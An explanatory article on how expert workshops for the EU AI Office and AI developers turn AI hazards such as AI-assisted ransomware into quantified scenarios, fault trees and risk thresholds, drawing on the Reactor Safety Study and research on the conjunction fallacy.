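# How expert workshops turn AI hazards into quantified risk scenarios and thresholds

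## What a risk workshop is asked to produce

Risk modelling means working out how a hazard could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have done it since the mid-twentieth century. They could usually list in advance the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail, and they had records of earlier part failures. With advanced AI, failures are much harder to list and records are much sparser, so regulators and AI developers rely on expert judgement. In a risk workshop, experts start with a vague concern, such as "AI could help someone build a weapon", and should finish with specific chains of events, numerical estimates for them, and a threshold at which somebody should act.

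The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the makers of general-purpose AI models, is one buyer of such workshops. It sought contractors through the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), a call for tenders that The EU AI Act Newsletter valued at €9.08 million. The call has six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth pays for software to test AI agents. In each of the first five, the contractor and the AI Office hold several workshops, which should produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and matching thresholds. Those results then guide the choice of tests to run on AI models. They matter because the AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict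 a model's availability.

Contractors for two of the lots have announced their projects. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, leads a three-year project on CBRN risk (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which specialises in risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. SecureBio will fit its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework and compare AI models with human experts (SecureBio, 2026). The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy, whose project runs to the end of 2028 (*AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, 2026). Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

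No comparable announcement is publicly known for cyber offence, loss of control or the software lot. For harmful manipulation, the only publicly known contractor is FAR.AI again, as a subcontractor that will do red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). None of the workshops' risk models, scenarios or thresholds appear to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission has published related work, including a paper in *Science* by staff of the AI Office and its Joint Research Centre on how much testing is enough. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) does not present that paper as a product of the tender.

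### What companies must do under the Code of Practice

AI companies have to do similar work themselves. The AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that come with frontier capabilities and could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to comply. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations.

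A company that signs first identifies its model's systemic risks, which must include CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk it writes scenarios, in whatever number and detail is "appropriate". It then models the risk by specifying the pathways to harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. Expert panels are one permitted source of information for this. Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in the assessment, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office before the model goes on the market.

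The Code requires companies to estimate risk but gives them wide latitude in how they do it. They can express an estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix with labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a single word such as "moderate". Companies must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for both modelling and estimation, but neither the two measures on these steps nor the glossary names a method. The glossary defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

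Researchers have not settled the matter either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and reported no consensus on what the state of the art is. It compares two leading proposals. One estimates risk scenario by scenario, and the other sets thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. The paper's open questions cover how to structure a risk model, collect expert estimates for it and judge its quality. For now, the AI Office would therefore find it hard to tell a company that its method falls short.

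This could cause problems once the tender's workshops deliver their results. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one arrangement in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. That comparison needs common units, because regulators can't check a rating of "moderate" against a limit set in deaths per year.

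### From a hazard to a question

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, without an account of how the harm would happen. "AI could help criminals attack hospitals" describes a hazard, but it is too vague to have a probability because it doesn't specify who attacks, with what help, which hospitals, what counts as an attack, or by when. Two experts could both answer "10%" and have different events in mind.

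A *scenario* fills in those blanks. Suppose a criminal group of up to ten people uses an AI model to break into the network of an EU hospital with at least 200 beds, and encrypts its patient records to demand a ransom. An expert can now answer a question about it:

> If groups with unrestricted use of a model that solves at least half the tasks in a named hacking benchmark made 100 such attempts during 2027, how many would leave the hospital without its records for more than 24 hours?

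Filling in each blank narrows the scenario. This one now excludes clinics with 150 beds and attacks by governments, so the answer covers only part of the original concern, and the organisers need other scenarios for the rest.

The experts must also answer the same question for groups that have no AI assistance. That answer is used to estimate the *baseline*, the risk that would exist anyway. *Uplift* is the increase in risk that AI adds to the baseline. Ransomware gangs attacked hospitals long before they had language models, so treating the total risk as AI risk would blame AI for many attacks that would have happened without it. The baseline gets harder to estimate as criminals adopt AI, because the experts must then imagine what those criminals would do without it.

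### Three questions and a formula

The usual definition of risk in safety engineering comes from Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, who proposed in 1981 that describing a risk means answering three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each scenario *s* has a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the set of these triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*). Touzet and colleagues build on this definition for AI. They treat scenario building and estimation as parts of the same task, and complain that published work on AI tends to do one without the other.

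For a scenario that people can attempt again and again, the second question splits in two: how often do they try, and how often does a try succeed? That gives the basic formula:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

Cybersecurity analysts already use a version of it called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson and colleagues consider the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk. FAIR users estimate a range for each factor instead of a single number. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from each range and combines the values. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range for the total.

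With invented single numbers, the hospital scenario might look like this:

| | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Harm per success | €10 million | €12 million | 1.2 |
| Expected harm per year | €20 million | €57.6 million | 2.9 |

The uplift is €37.6 million a year. None of the three factors doubles, but the expected harm nearly triples because the increases multiply. Errors multiply too, so an expert panel that somewhat overestimates each factor will overestimate the expected harm by much more.

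The formula works only if the third factor, harm per success, is an average over the attacks that succeed. An expert asked about "a typical attack" may well give a different figure. Suppose half of the 40 baseline attempts come from skilled gangs, who succeed 9% of the time and do €18 million of damage per success. The other half come from amateurs, who succeed 1% of the time and do €2 million of damage per success. The average success rate is 5% and the plain average of the two damage figures is €10 million, which again gives €20 million a year. The true figure is €32.8 million, because the gangs carry out nearly all the successful attacks. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies like this one between success rate and damage.

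The product also leaves out information. Two hospital attacks a year costing €10 million each have the same expected annual harm as a €10 billion disaster once in 500 years, but few governments would treat them alike. This is a good reason to record the answers to the three questions as well as the product.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose everybody knew for certain that 5% of attempts succeed. Out of 40 independent attempts a year, two would succeed on average, but about one year in eight would have no successful attacks and about one in twenty would have five or more. Statisticians call this variation between outcomes *aleatory* uncertainty. Nobody could predict which kind of year comes next, however much they researched hospital security.

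Nobody actually knows that the rate is 5%. It might be 1% or 15%. This uncertainty about the true value is called *epistemic* uncertainty, and evidence can reduce it. Touzet and colleagues argue that the uncertainty around advanced AI is largely epistemic. There is little historical data on AI, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and even developers cannot fully explain how their trained systems work.

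Workshop organisers have to separate an expert's uncertainty about the success rate of attacks from the variation due to luck, because an answer of "between zero and five successful attacks" could reflect either. The expert may be sure of the rate and allowing for luck, or may have very little idea of the rate. The difference matters to anyone using the estimate because good and bad luck roughly cancel out over many years, while a wrong success rate makes every year's forecast wrong in the same direction.

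### Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

Most of the numbers that AI companies publish about dangerous capabilities are test scores. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, so a score should be an input to a risk model. Risk is measured in harm and likelihood, so it can't be expressed as a share of tasks solved.

In the hospital scenario, suppose a new model solves 80% of the tasks in the hacking benchmark and its predecessor solved 40%. If most gangs get in by tricking an employee into giving up a password, better hacking may barely change the success rate. If hospitals keep good backups, a successful attack may do little damage. But if a company released a model with the same score as the last one, free and without safeguards, the number of attempts could jump. The score is also little help in working out who wants to attack hospitals. Some of the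 missing evidence has to come from real-world use. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office showed companies how studying a model's use after release can contribute to risk assessment.

Benchmark scores are still hard to do without, because a company can run a benchmark in an afternoon but nobody can measure next year's ransomware damage today. Companies can therefore set thresholds for either harm or capability. A *risk threshold* is a level of harm judged unacceptable, such as €50 million a year in expected losses from the hospital scenario. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers a safeguard or restriction, such as 60% on the benchmark. Under the Code, companies normally set their limits as capability tiers and may add risk estimates, but they must justify how the tiers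 keep the risk acceptable. That justification requires an estimate of how much harm goes with a given score. A benchmark that experts link to a quantity in the risk model, such as the success rate, is called a *key risk indicator*, and making that link is perhaps the most useful thing a workshop can do.

Typically, the organisers first pick a few scenarios and break each into steps, often with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the harm to its causes. They recruit experts and write the questions. The experts give estimates, look at the group's answers and estimate again, often using some version of the Delphi method, in which the rounds are anonymous. The organisers then combine the answers and run them through the risk model, and someone with the authority to do so sets the threshold.

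## Choosing which scenarios to model

Organisers of a risk workshop have time to model only a few scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues of SaferAI found in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that a single cyber scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Most of what could go wrong therefore stays out of the model, and whoever chooses the scenarios influences the final number before any expert has estimated anything. Organisers can choose scenarios by imagining contrasting futures, filling in a grid of attackers and targets, or searching through the properties of the AI system.

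### Contrasting futures

Scenario planning began with Herman Kahn, a strategist who studied nuclear war in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Kahn had no past wars between nuclear powers from which to calculate odds, so he wrote out, step by step, how one might start and escalate, and used the stories to find decisions that officials hadn't thought about. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell turned the technique into a business routine. They described several futures in which oil kept flowing and one in which oil-producing countries cut supply and prices jumped. Shell's managers had already discussed an oil shock when one came in October 1973.

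In a common version of the method, planners start from a decision and list the forces that affect it. They set aside the forces whose direction is clear, pick the two most uncertain ones, and combine the extremes of each into four futures. For ransomware in hospitals, the two might be whether free AI models become good at hacking and whether hospitals keep backups that attackers can't reach. A health ministry could then check its plans against all four futures. Without estimating any probabilities, it might find that restricting commercial AI models helps only if the free ones stay bad at hacking.

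Shell's planners deliberately left out probabilities because managers who see percentages tend to plan for the most likely future and ignore the rest. The method is therefore poorly suited to a workshop that must produce a number. Each of the four futures could contain thousands of attacks or none, so organisers can't combine them into an expected loss. Still, they can use an afternoon of scenario planning to find out which assumptions their risk model will depend on.

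### The actor, target and vector grid

SaferAI's method produces scenarios that experts can put numbers on. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues take the actors from a RAND scale that runs from hobbyist hackers (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). They take the targets from official lists of critical infrastructure, such as finance, healthcare and transport. The types of attack come from Rodriguez and colleagues' study of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Five levels of actor, 16 sectors and seven types of attack make 560 combinations.

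Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also considered adding separate lists to the grid for the attacker's intent and the strength of the target's defences. They added neither, because intent follows from the actor and the vector, and the description of the target can cover its defences. A list with five levels of defence would have increased the number of combinations from 560 to 2,800.

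SaferAI's researchers then narrow down the combinations, favouring those that have been common in the past and dropping implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. Among the rest, they look for attacks where AI would make the attacker more skilled, let the attacker work faster and on a larger scale, or make possible something that wasn't before. Barrett and colleagues keep a scenario only if they expect AI to noticeably raise the chance of success, the number of attacks or the strength of the defences an attacker can take on. Cybersecurity experts check the choices. SaferAI ended up with nine scenarios.

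Another team can repeat this procedure with the same lists and see which combinations SaferAI threw out. The weak point is the filter for AI's expected effect, because the organisers have to guess how much AI adds to each attack before choosing which ones to ask the experts about. If they wrongly guess that AI adds little to an attack, the experts never get the chance to correct them. The filter also probably makes the average uplift across the nine scenarios higher than the average across all cybercrime.

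Nine scenarios cover less than 2% of the grid, so each has to represent many others. Murray and colleagues say the first step in setting a threshold is to work out how a modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents. They don't explain how to do this, and it looks hard. For example, a ransomware attack on a small company may be a fair guide to attacks on other small companies but a bad guide to attacks on banks.

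### A systematic search for hazards

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from the AI system instead of the attacker. It adapts the methods engineers use on nuclear reactors, and its main addition is a taxonomy for finding hazards, with four categories: the system's capabilities, such as planning; its knowledge of risky fields, such as biology; its "affordances", meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let it act; and the parts of society or nature it could harm. Assessors work through the entries one at a time and write scenarios for each, giving priority to the most severe.

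Assessors have several techniques for choosing which scenarios to model. In one, called "bottleneck analysis", they raise one property to the highest level it could plausibly reach, hold everything else fixed, and work out what new harm becomes possible. For example, if a hospital let its AI assistant change the backup settings, the assistant could do new kinds of damage without becoming more intelligent.

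Assessors also look separately for harm from competence, where a system succeeds at something unwanted, and from incompetence, where it fails at its job. An assistant could cause the first kind by finding a flaw in the hospital's software for a criminal, and the second by mistakenly deleting the backups a week before an ordinary ransomware attack. SaferAI's grid would probably not cover the deleted backups, because AI is the attacker's tool in its scenarios, and this assistant works for the hospital.

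Finally, assessors combine properties. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system with strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network. Together these could let it plan a sophisticated attack that it couldn't plan if any were missing.

The drawback is the amount of work. The published taxonomy has ten broad groups containing about 60 finer entries, which can form roughly 1,800 pairs. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming". Assessors also have no fixed stopping point, so they decide when they have looked at enough scenarios and write down why. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a deep assessment may take more resources than a small organisation has, or more time than an urgent decision allows. They also warn that assessors may fixate on the supplied categories and examples, which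 are meant to broaden their thinking, and imagine a narrower range of scenarios as a result.

Their defence is that "a mediocre answer to the right question" often matters more than "an excellent answer to the wrong question". That is a fair reason to use the search to find candidate scenarios, but a workshop still has to cut them to a handful. A sensible compromise would be to run the search only on the ten broad groups and add the results to the grid before pruning.

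### Making a scenario precise enough to estimate

A candidate usually starts out as a phrase such as "AI-assisted attack on the power grid". Before experts can estimate it, the organisers have to settle at least six things:

| | What experts might picture | A usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A bored teenager, or a military unit | A criminal group of about ten full-time professionals with no state backing |
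| Target | One substation, or a national grid | One EU electricity distributor with 200,000 to 500,000 customers |
| Defences | Shared passwords, or round-the-clock monitoring | Separate office and control networks, with security staff on duty in working hours |
| Time limit | This year, or ever | The attack starts during 2027 |
| AI access | A public chatbot that refuses to help, or a stolen model that doesn't | Unlimited use of a named model without safeguards, throughout 2027 |
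| Unit of harm | Any power cut, lost output, or deaths | Customer-hours without electricity |

The scenario also needs to describe the target's defences, which are easy to forget because the story is about the attacker. A group that nearly always gets into a company with shared passwords may rarely get into one that monitors its network day and night. For the baseline, the organisers keep everything in the scenario the same except AI access, which they set to "none".

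The unit of harm determines whether the scenarios can be compared or added up. Barrett and colleagues use US dollars throughout, which makes harms easy to total but requires putting a price on everything that matters. Wisakanto and colleagues use a six-level severity scale with separate measures for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Assessors can use it to rank very different harms, but they can't meaningfully add a "level 3" to a "level 4".

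### Why detailed stories seem likely

Each line in the right-hand column makes the scenario less likely, because fewer possible futures fit it. It also makes the scenario easier to picture, which tends to make people think it is more likely.

"A and B" can never be more likely than A alone, since every case of "A and B" is also a case of A. Yet people regularly judge it more likely, a mistake that *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) named the conjunction fallacy. In the paper's best-known experiment, students read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. 85% of them judged "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Doctors made a similar mistake about combinations of symptoms.

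Some of the students may have misunderstood the word "probable", so Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version with money at stake, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes. Students bet on a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't win unless the shorter one does too, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die.

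The experiment closest to a risk workshop took place at a forecasting congress in July 1982, with 115 professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the USA and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave systematically higher probabilities, although its event was a special case of the first group's.

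The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such "biases are not biases", and that they largely disappear when people judge how often something happens instead of the probability of a single event. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that judgements of frequency also show large, systematic errors. One of the 1983 experiments supports their reply. Some people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", and others estimated how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. The first estimate was almost three times the second, even though every seven-letter word that ends in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

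Another objection is that people who see both statements about Linda may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". This can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each group saw only one statement. But because the groups were separate, it's unclear which group's answer was worse. The invasion story may have made the second group overconfident, or the first group may have guessed too low because they couldn't think of a reason for a diplomatic break.

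If a panel picks its short list by voting for the likeliest scenarios, a six-step story about an AI agent blacking out a city may get more votes than a dull entry such as "criminals steal passwords". Even if each of the six steps has an 80% chance of following the one before, the whole story has only a 26% chance. A partial remedy is to write the broader event above each scenario, have the panel list several ways that event could happen, and get an estimate for it first. That estimate then sets an upper limit for the detailed scenario. The experts may still overrate detailed scenarios in later questions. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky warns that people who correct themselves when they see the broad and detailed statements side by side have fixed only that one problem.

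### What an incomplete list does to the total

If the scenarios don't overlap, the total risk is the sum of their expected harms. Leaving a scenario out is therefore the same as estimating its harm at zero. Suppose a panel models four kinds of attack on hospitals that each cost €20 million a year, and misses six others that each cost €5 million. It will report €80 million, when the true figure is €110 million. Better estimates for the first four would do nothing to close the gap. (A tree that omits a branch can cause the same problem inside a single scenario.)

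For this reason, participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound is still useful for finding the main pathways to harm or comparing two safeguards, but much less useful for showing that a model is safe. If the risk from the modelled scenarios alone exceeds a regulator's limit, the regulator has a reason to act, but if it falls below the limit, the missing scenarios could still push the total above it.

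Nobody has an objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough. Jackson and colleagues note that coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established taxonomies, and that loss of control is harder to cover because it lacks historical parallels. They want researchers to develop ways to measure coverage and to determine whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central figure or an upper bound.

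The total may not even be a lower bound, because the estimates for the listed scenarios could be too high. Vivid stories tend to push estimates up, and overlapping scenarios inflate the total further. For example, a panel that models both "ransomware against hospitals" and "attacks that start with a stolen password" will count some attacks twice. These errors raise the total while missing scenarios lower it, and a panel can't know which effect is larger. Organisers can at least list the scenarios they rejected, with a reason and a rough size for each, so that readers can see what the total leaves out.

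### Attacks that have never happened

Past incidents are a natural guide to which scenarios matter, but the records of them are incomplete. Participants in the workshop on open problems pointed out that incident reports suffer from selection effects, and that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. An attack that relied heavily on AI may therefore look like an ordinary one in these records.

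New kinds of attack are even easier to miss. Experts suggested to SaferAI that an AI agent might attack self-driving cars with an AI "worm", a program that spreads by itself. That scenario has a new actor, a new target and a new vector. The grid has no natural place for it, because RAND's scale ranks human attackers and the list of vectors comes from past attempts. Even if the organisers added a place, the preference for historically common attacks would make the scenario less likely to be chosen. SaferAI partly makes up for this by deliberately including a few novel elements, but its researchers still have to think of them.

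Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours historically common scenarios. They argue that this may be justified over the next 12 months because novel scenarios "likely represent a fairly small part of the risk universe". That is plausible for the number of attacks, because criminals have little reason to abandon methods that work, and new ones take time to spread. It is less convincing for damage, since a single attack that nobody had prepared for could do more damage than a year of routine ransomware. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

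The defence also covers only the 12 months from December 2025, which are almost over. The AI Office's project on CBRN risk runs for three years, so a list drawn up at its start would need several revisions to stay within a one-year horizon. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally preferred to update risk models when the evidence changes, for example after a novel attack or the release of a much more capable AI model, instead of relying on fixed dates alone. For attacks without precedent, a model release is the more useful trigger because the organisers can revise the list before anyone is harmed.

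## Breaking a scenario into a fault tree or event tree

Organisers use fault trees and event trees to estimate how likely a harm is from the likelihoods of events that experts can judge more easily. Few experts can say offhand how likely a criminal group is to cut off a hospital's access to its patient records for more than a day, but more can say how often staff give away a password or how often backups turn out to be unusable. A fault tree works back from the harm to its possible causes, while an event tree works forward from a first event to what could follow. Fault trees originated in aerospace, where engineers used them on the Minuteman missile, and the nuclear industry adopted them in the 1960s, according to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

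### Working back from the harm

To draw a fault tree, the organisers write the harm at the top and ask what would have to happen just before it. They join the causes with an AND gate if all of them must happen, or an OR gate if any one is enough. They repeat this for each cause until they reach "basic events", which are simple enough to quantify from expert judgement or records.

In the hospital scenario, the top gate is an AND with three inputs: the attackers get into the network, they encrypt the records, and the hospital fails to restore them within a day. The attackers can get in with a stolen password OR through an unpatched software flaw. The restoration fails if they have wiped the backups OR if the work takes more than a day.

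If the inputs to a gate are independent, its probability is:

**AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

**OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

The OR formula subtracts the chance that none of the causes occurs from 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding through a password and a 10% chance through a flaw. The attackers then get in with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. If there is a 30% chance that the backups are wiped and a 20% chance that restoration is slow, the restoration fails with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. With a 50% chance that the attackers encrypt the records, the probability of the harm is 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.44, or about 6.2%.

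A *minimal cut set* is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the harm, so if any one is removed, the rest are not enough. This tree has four, each combining the encryption with one way in and one reason why the restoration fails. A safeguard that stopped the encryption would block all four, while patching the software would block only two. The organisers can work this out before the experts estimate anything.

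Analysts often add up the probabilities of the cut sets as a shortcut. Here the sum is 7.5% instead of 6.2%, because it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together. The error is negligible when every basic event is rare, but many steps in an AI scenario aren't rare. Even in the nuclear industry, which relies on cut sets almost everywhere, *Can We Trust PSA?* found that they gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. (PSA stands for probabilistic safety assessment.)

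The tree also omits some ways of getting in, such as bribing an employee or going through the company that maintains the hospital's scanners. Modellers can account for these with a *leak* term, an extra input to an OR gate that stands for everything they haven't listed. A 5% leak would raise the chance of getting in from 28% to 31.6%, and the chance of harm to 7.0%. Omitting the leak lowers the estimate, just as omitting a scenario lowers the total. A leak can't make up for a missing input to an AND gate, though. If the attackers also have to evade the hospital's monitoring and the tree omits that step, the estimate will be too high.

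### Working forward from a first event

Event trees are better for working out how bad the consequences could get. Suppose staff notice 40 of 100 hospital break-ins in time to throw the attackers out. In 50 of the other 60, the attackers encrypt the records. The hospital recovers within a day in 30 of those cases, at a cost of €1 million each, and within a month in 15, at €10 million each. In the last five, the hospital never fully recovers and loses €60 million. The average loss is €4.8 million per break-in, and more than 60% of the total comes from the five worst cases.

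Each number in an event tree depends on what has already happened. The 30 quick recoveries are 60% of the hospitals whose records the attackers encrypted, and those hospitals may well be worse run than average. The rule for a path through the tree is:

**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)**

This is exact whether or not the steps are independent, provided that the experts really answer the conditional questions.

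Analysts often use both kinds of tree, with an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to estimate the probability at each fork. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, described the two as different ways of cutting a manageable piece out of one impossibly large diagram, and thought it "feckless" to argue about which was better. But they pointed out that neither handles matters of degree well. A valve can leak instead of being open or closed, and fires vary in size. Attackers can likewise encrypt only some of a hospital's records, so the modellers have to decide how many must be encrypted for the event to count as having happened.

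SaferAI's cyber models have a simpler structure. Murray and colleagues start from the formula for expected harm. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, and they split the success rate into a probability for each tactic the attack requires. The tactics form a single AND gate, or equivalently a single path through an event tree.

### When the steps share a cause

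Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

Now suppose that success depends on something nobody knows, such as whether the attackers' AI model is really good at hacking. It is equally likely to be good or bad. If it's good, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and if it's bad, 10%. Each step still succeeds 50% of the time on average, so experts who consider one step at a time could give exactly the same five answers as before. But the probability of the whole attack is now:

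**½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%**

That is nearly ten times higher. Conditional questions would give the right answer if the experts reasoned carefully. The first step has a 50% chance. If it succeeds, that is evidence that the model is good, so the second step has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the last two about 90% each. An expert who forgets to update will keep saying 50%. It's probably easier to ask experts directly how likely the model is to be good, which is the hidden factor, and how likely each step is in either case. Multi-step arguments about power-seeking AI raise the same problem.

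Dependence has the opposite effect on an OR gate. If the attackers need only one of five alternative routes to work, at least one works 97% of the time when the routes are independent, but only 70% under the same hidden factor.

Defenders tend to face the AND version, because harm usually requires all their safeguards to fail. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

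Neglecting common causes can make accident probabilities implausibly low. In the mid-1960s, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower rate, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. Bartel reports that the Commission attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents and left the study unpublished.

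AI risk models can contain the same error. Jackson and colleagues found that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. Dealing with every dependence separately is a lot of work, because 5 parameters form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and 10 parameters form 45.

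A Bayesian network works better than a plain tree when one uncertain factor affects many steps. The modellers draw an arrow from "the AI model is good at hacking" to each of the five steps, then enter each step's probability of success if the model is good at hacking and if it isn't. They can update the network as evidence arrives. If a disappointing test result lowers the probability that the model is good at hacking from 50% to 20%, the probability of the whole attack falls from 30% to 12%, and nobody has to re-estimate the five steps.

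The network takes much more work to quantify when an event has many causes. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 conditional probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, so a panel could spend weeks on a single event. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, which Jackson and colleagues consider a poor fit for situations where attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other.

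### What people overlook when branches are missing

A leak term is only useful if experts can judge how much the tree omits. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems". Some college students saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a tree with three branches missing. All of them estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading. The instructions warned that the listed categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

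If the students had allowed for the missing branches, "other" would have absorbed their share. Slovic and colleagues give the results, along with those of a repeat with professional mechanics:

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
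| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group shifted most of the missing share to the branches it could see. The battery's share went from 26% to 43%. The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience and still gave "other" only half of what they should have. The groups of mechanics were small, with 13 seeing the full tree, and the experiment compared groups with each other, so it can't show whose answers were most accurate. A second study found that people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall, which is more worrying for a risk workshop.

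Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. The first is that people don't think of causes the tree doesn't show. The second is that the headings are ambiguous, so someone might file a broken starter under "battery". The third is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Organisers can guard against each by having the experts list causes before they see the tree, defining what each branch covers, and saying openly that the tree is a draft.

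The way organisers divide a branch also affects the estimates. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012) found that people gave a branch more total weight when it was shown as two branches. An organiser who splits "stolen password" into "password bought online" and "employee tricked by email" may therefore get a higher total for stolen passwords without adding any information.

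### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known test of these methods is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The Atomic Energy Commission launched it in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen of MIT, and the newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version. More than 50 people worked for three years to estimate the risk of a severe accident at two reactors. No commercial reactor core had ever melted, so they couldn't estimate the risk by counting past meltdowns. Instead, they broke each reactor into subsystems and looked for failure records. Where records were missing, they used simplified models, then expert judgement as a last resort. They combined the results using event trees and fault trees. The study found that small coolant leaks contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had worried safety engineers most.

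The NRC later asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Hal Lewis, to review the study. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the method was sound and should be used more. They couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, because it had errors in both directions. For example, it overstated the risk by not accounting for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, but may have understated it in its treatment of common-cause failures. They were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated" because of sparse data, common causes that nobody could quantify, and some plainly wrong statistics. Slovic and colleagues add that the study set its confidence bounds with a procedure that had made people very overconfident in experiments.

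The review accepted that no tree can be mathematically complete. Analysts need to show that the omissions are small, but in this case the reviewers struggled even to follow the calculations from one step to the next. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than the limit set by experience.

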